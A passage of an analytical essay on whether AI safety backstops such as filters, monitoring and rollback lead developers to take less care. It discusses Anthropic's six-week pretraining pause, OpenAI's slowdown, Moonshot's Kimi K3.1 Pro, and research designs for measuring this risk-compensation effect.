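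At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would use up about half its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment.

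OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down by themselves, at least for a while, which is evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

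The pauses are weaker evidence against risk compensation. In July OpenAI learned that its models were more dangerous and its containment less reliable than it had thought, so slowing down may have been risk compensation in reverse. To tell whether OpenAI compensates, we would need to see what it does when its protection improves.

The release of Astra gives some indication of whether developers compensate. OpenAI released it with stronger protections on September 3, less than four weeks after the report that the company was slowing development. We would expect this sequence if safeguards allow a company to release a riskier model. But OpenAI's rules also called for it, so the episode does not prove that the company was wrong to go ahead or that the release made the public less safe.

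Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a reaction to bad news, because Amodei said the company was raising its own standard. The delay is good evidence that a developer can choose to take more care. But Anthropic will presumably begin training once it is satisfied with the improvements, and nobody outside the company knows whether the improvements will lead it to train a more ambitious model than it had planned.

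Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. When a company announces and ends a pause on its own, outsiders learn little about how much work it put off or what it would have done otherwise.

### Open-weight models as a comparison

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on rollback or enforced filters. If backstops lead developers to take less care, we would expect open-weight developers to take more care before release, or to hold back their most dangerous models.

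The Chinese company Moonshot took an extra precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. People who download the model can't switch this protection off as they could a filter, although further training might restore some of the missing skill.

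But Kimi's predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. The score rose by 48 points with the precaution and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot took more care over the training data but still released a model that it couldn't recall and that was much better at hacking than its previous one. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview until it had filters. Of these two companies, the one without enforceable backstops appears less cautious about what it releases, which is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

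One reason not to draw that conclusion is that developers choose whether to publish their models' parameters, and those who worry less about misuse may be more willing to, just as cautious drivers may be more likely to buy airbags. Moonshot and Anthropic also work under different laws and have different customers. And a company whose model is less capable than its competitors' may think releasing it adds little danger, the kind of reasoning Williams and colleagues criticised.

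The difference between the backstops is also less clear-cut than the comparison requires. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can also run the model on its own computers, with filters and monitoring. And a score on a hacking test measures what a model can do, not how much harm people do with it.

Studying a company that releases both open-weight and hosted models would be more informative. Its managers, competitors and legal duties would be much the same for each, so researchers could check whether it tests an open-weight model for longer than a hosted model of similar ability. Even then, the company might both test open-weight models more because their release can't be undone and publish the weights of only its safer models. Researchers would need to see which models it considered publishing but kept.

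### A better test

Researchers could study AI developers much as they studied American seat belt laws, because developers adopt backstops at different times, just as states adopted those laws at different times. Suppose two developers each spend 1,000 hours testing a model. One then adds a monitoring system and spends 700 hours testing its next model, while the other adds nothing and spends 850. If competition and better tools affected both developers equally, those pressures account for 150 of the 300 hours the first developer cut, and monitoring accounts for the other 150.

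A company may add a backstop because it is about to release something dangerous, and that danger would also affect how long it tests. Researchers could avoid this problem if a company gave a new backstop to some teams before others, in random order. They would need enough teams to make a misleading result unlikely. If three of six teams go first, there are only 20 ways to choose those three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. If six of 12 teams go first, there are 924 ways. The teams would also have to work fairly independently, or those still waiting for the backstop might relax because they knew it was coming.

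Each team would need to record its testing in the same way, including hours worked, computing power and how many days outside testers had with the model. Anthropic already plans to keep central records of all its critical development work, which could supply much of this information. To account for tests that come to take less effort, researchers could also plant known faults in trial versions of a model and count how many the testers find. If hours fall but testers find as many faults as before, the team has probably become more efficient rather than less careful.

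The planted faults would also help estimate the offset. Suppose testers miss 10 per cent of faults, and a new backstop catches half of those they miss. If they keep testing as before, 5 per cent of faults will reach the public and do harm. If they relax and miss 15 per cent, 7.5 per cent will reach the public. The backstop still helps, but half its expected benefit is lost, so the offset is 0.5. This estimate assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones, which is least likely for dangers nobody has thought of.

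To detect riskier releases, researchers would need several years of results from testing successive models without safeguards. If a developer's released models become more dangerous soon after its filters improve, and those of developers without new filters don't, the filters are a likely cause. Before adding a backstop, a developer could also record which models it would release without it and how much harm it expects the backstop to prevent. Comparing these predictions with what happened would help researchers distinguish compensation from mistaken confidence.

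Researchers should measure harm that the backstop can't prevent, just as earlier studies used deaths outside cars to test Peltzman's theory. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't directly prevent bad medical advice or faulty software. If those problems became more common at one developer after it added the filter, but not at other companies, that developer might be taking less care in general. Researchers would have to count the harm per user, because a more popular model causes more harm in total even if it is just as safe.

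Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, since it would reveal their plans and weaknesses, but outsiders could examine it in confidence. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check the testing records and see which releases a company had considered and rejected.
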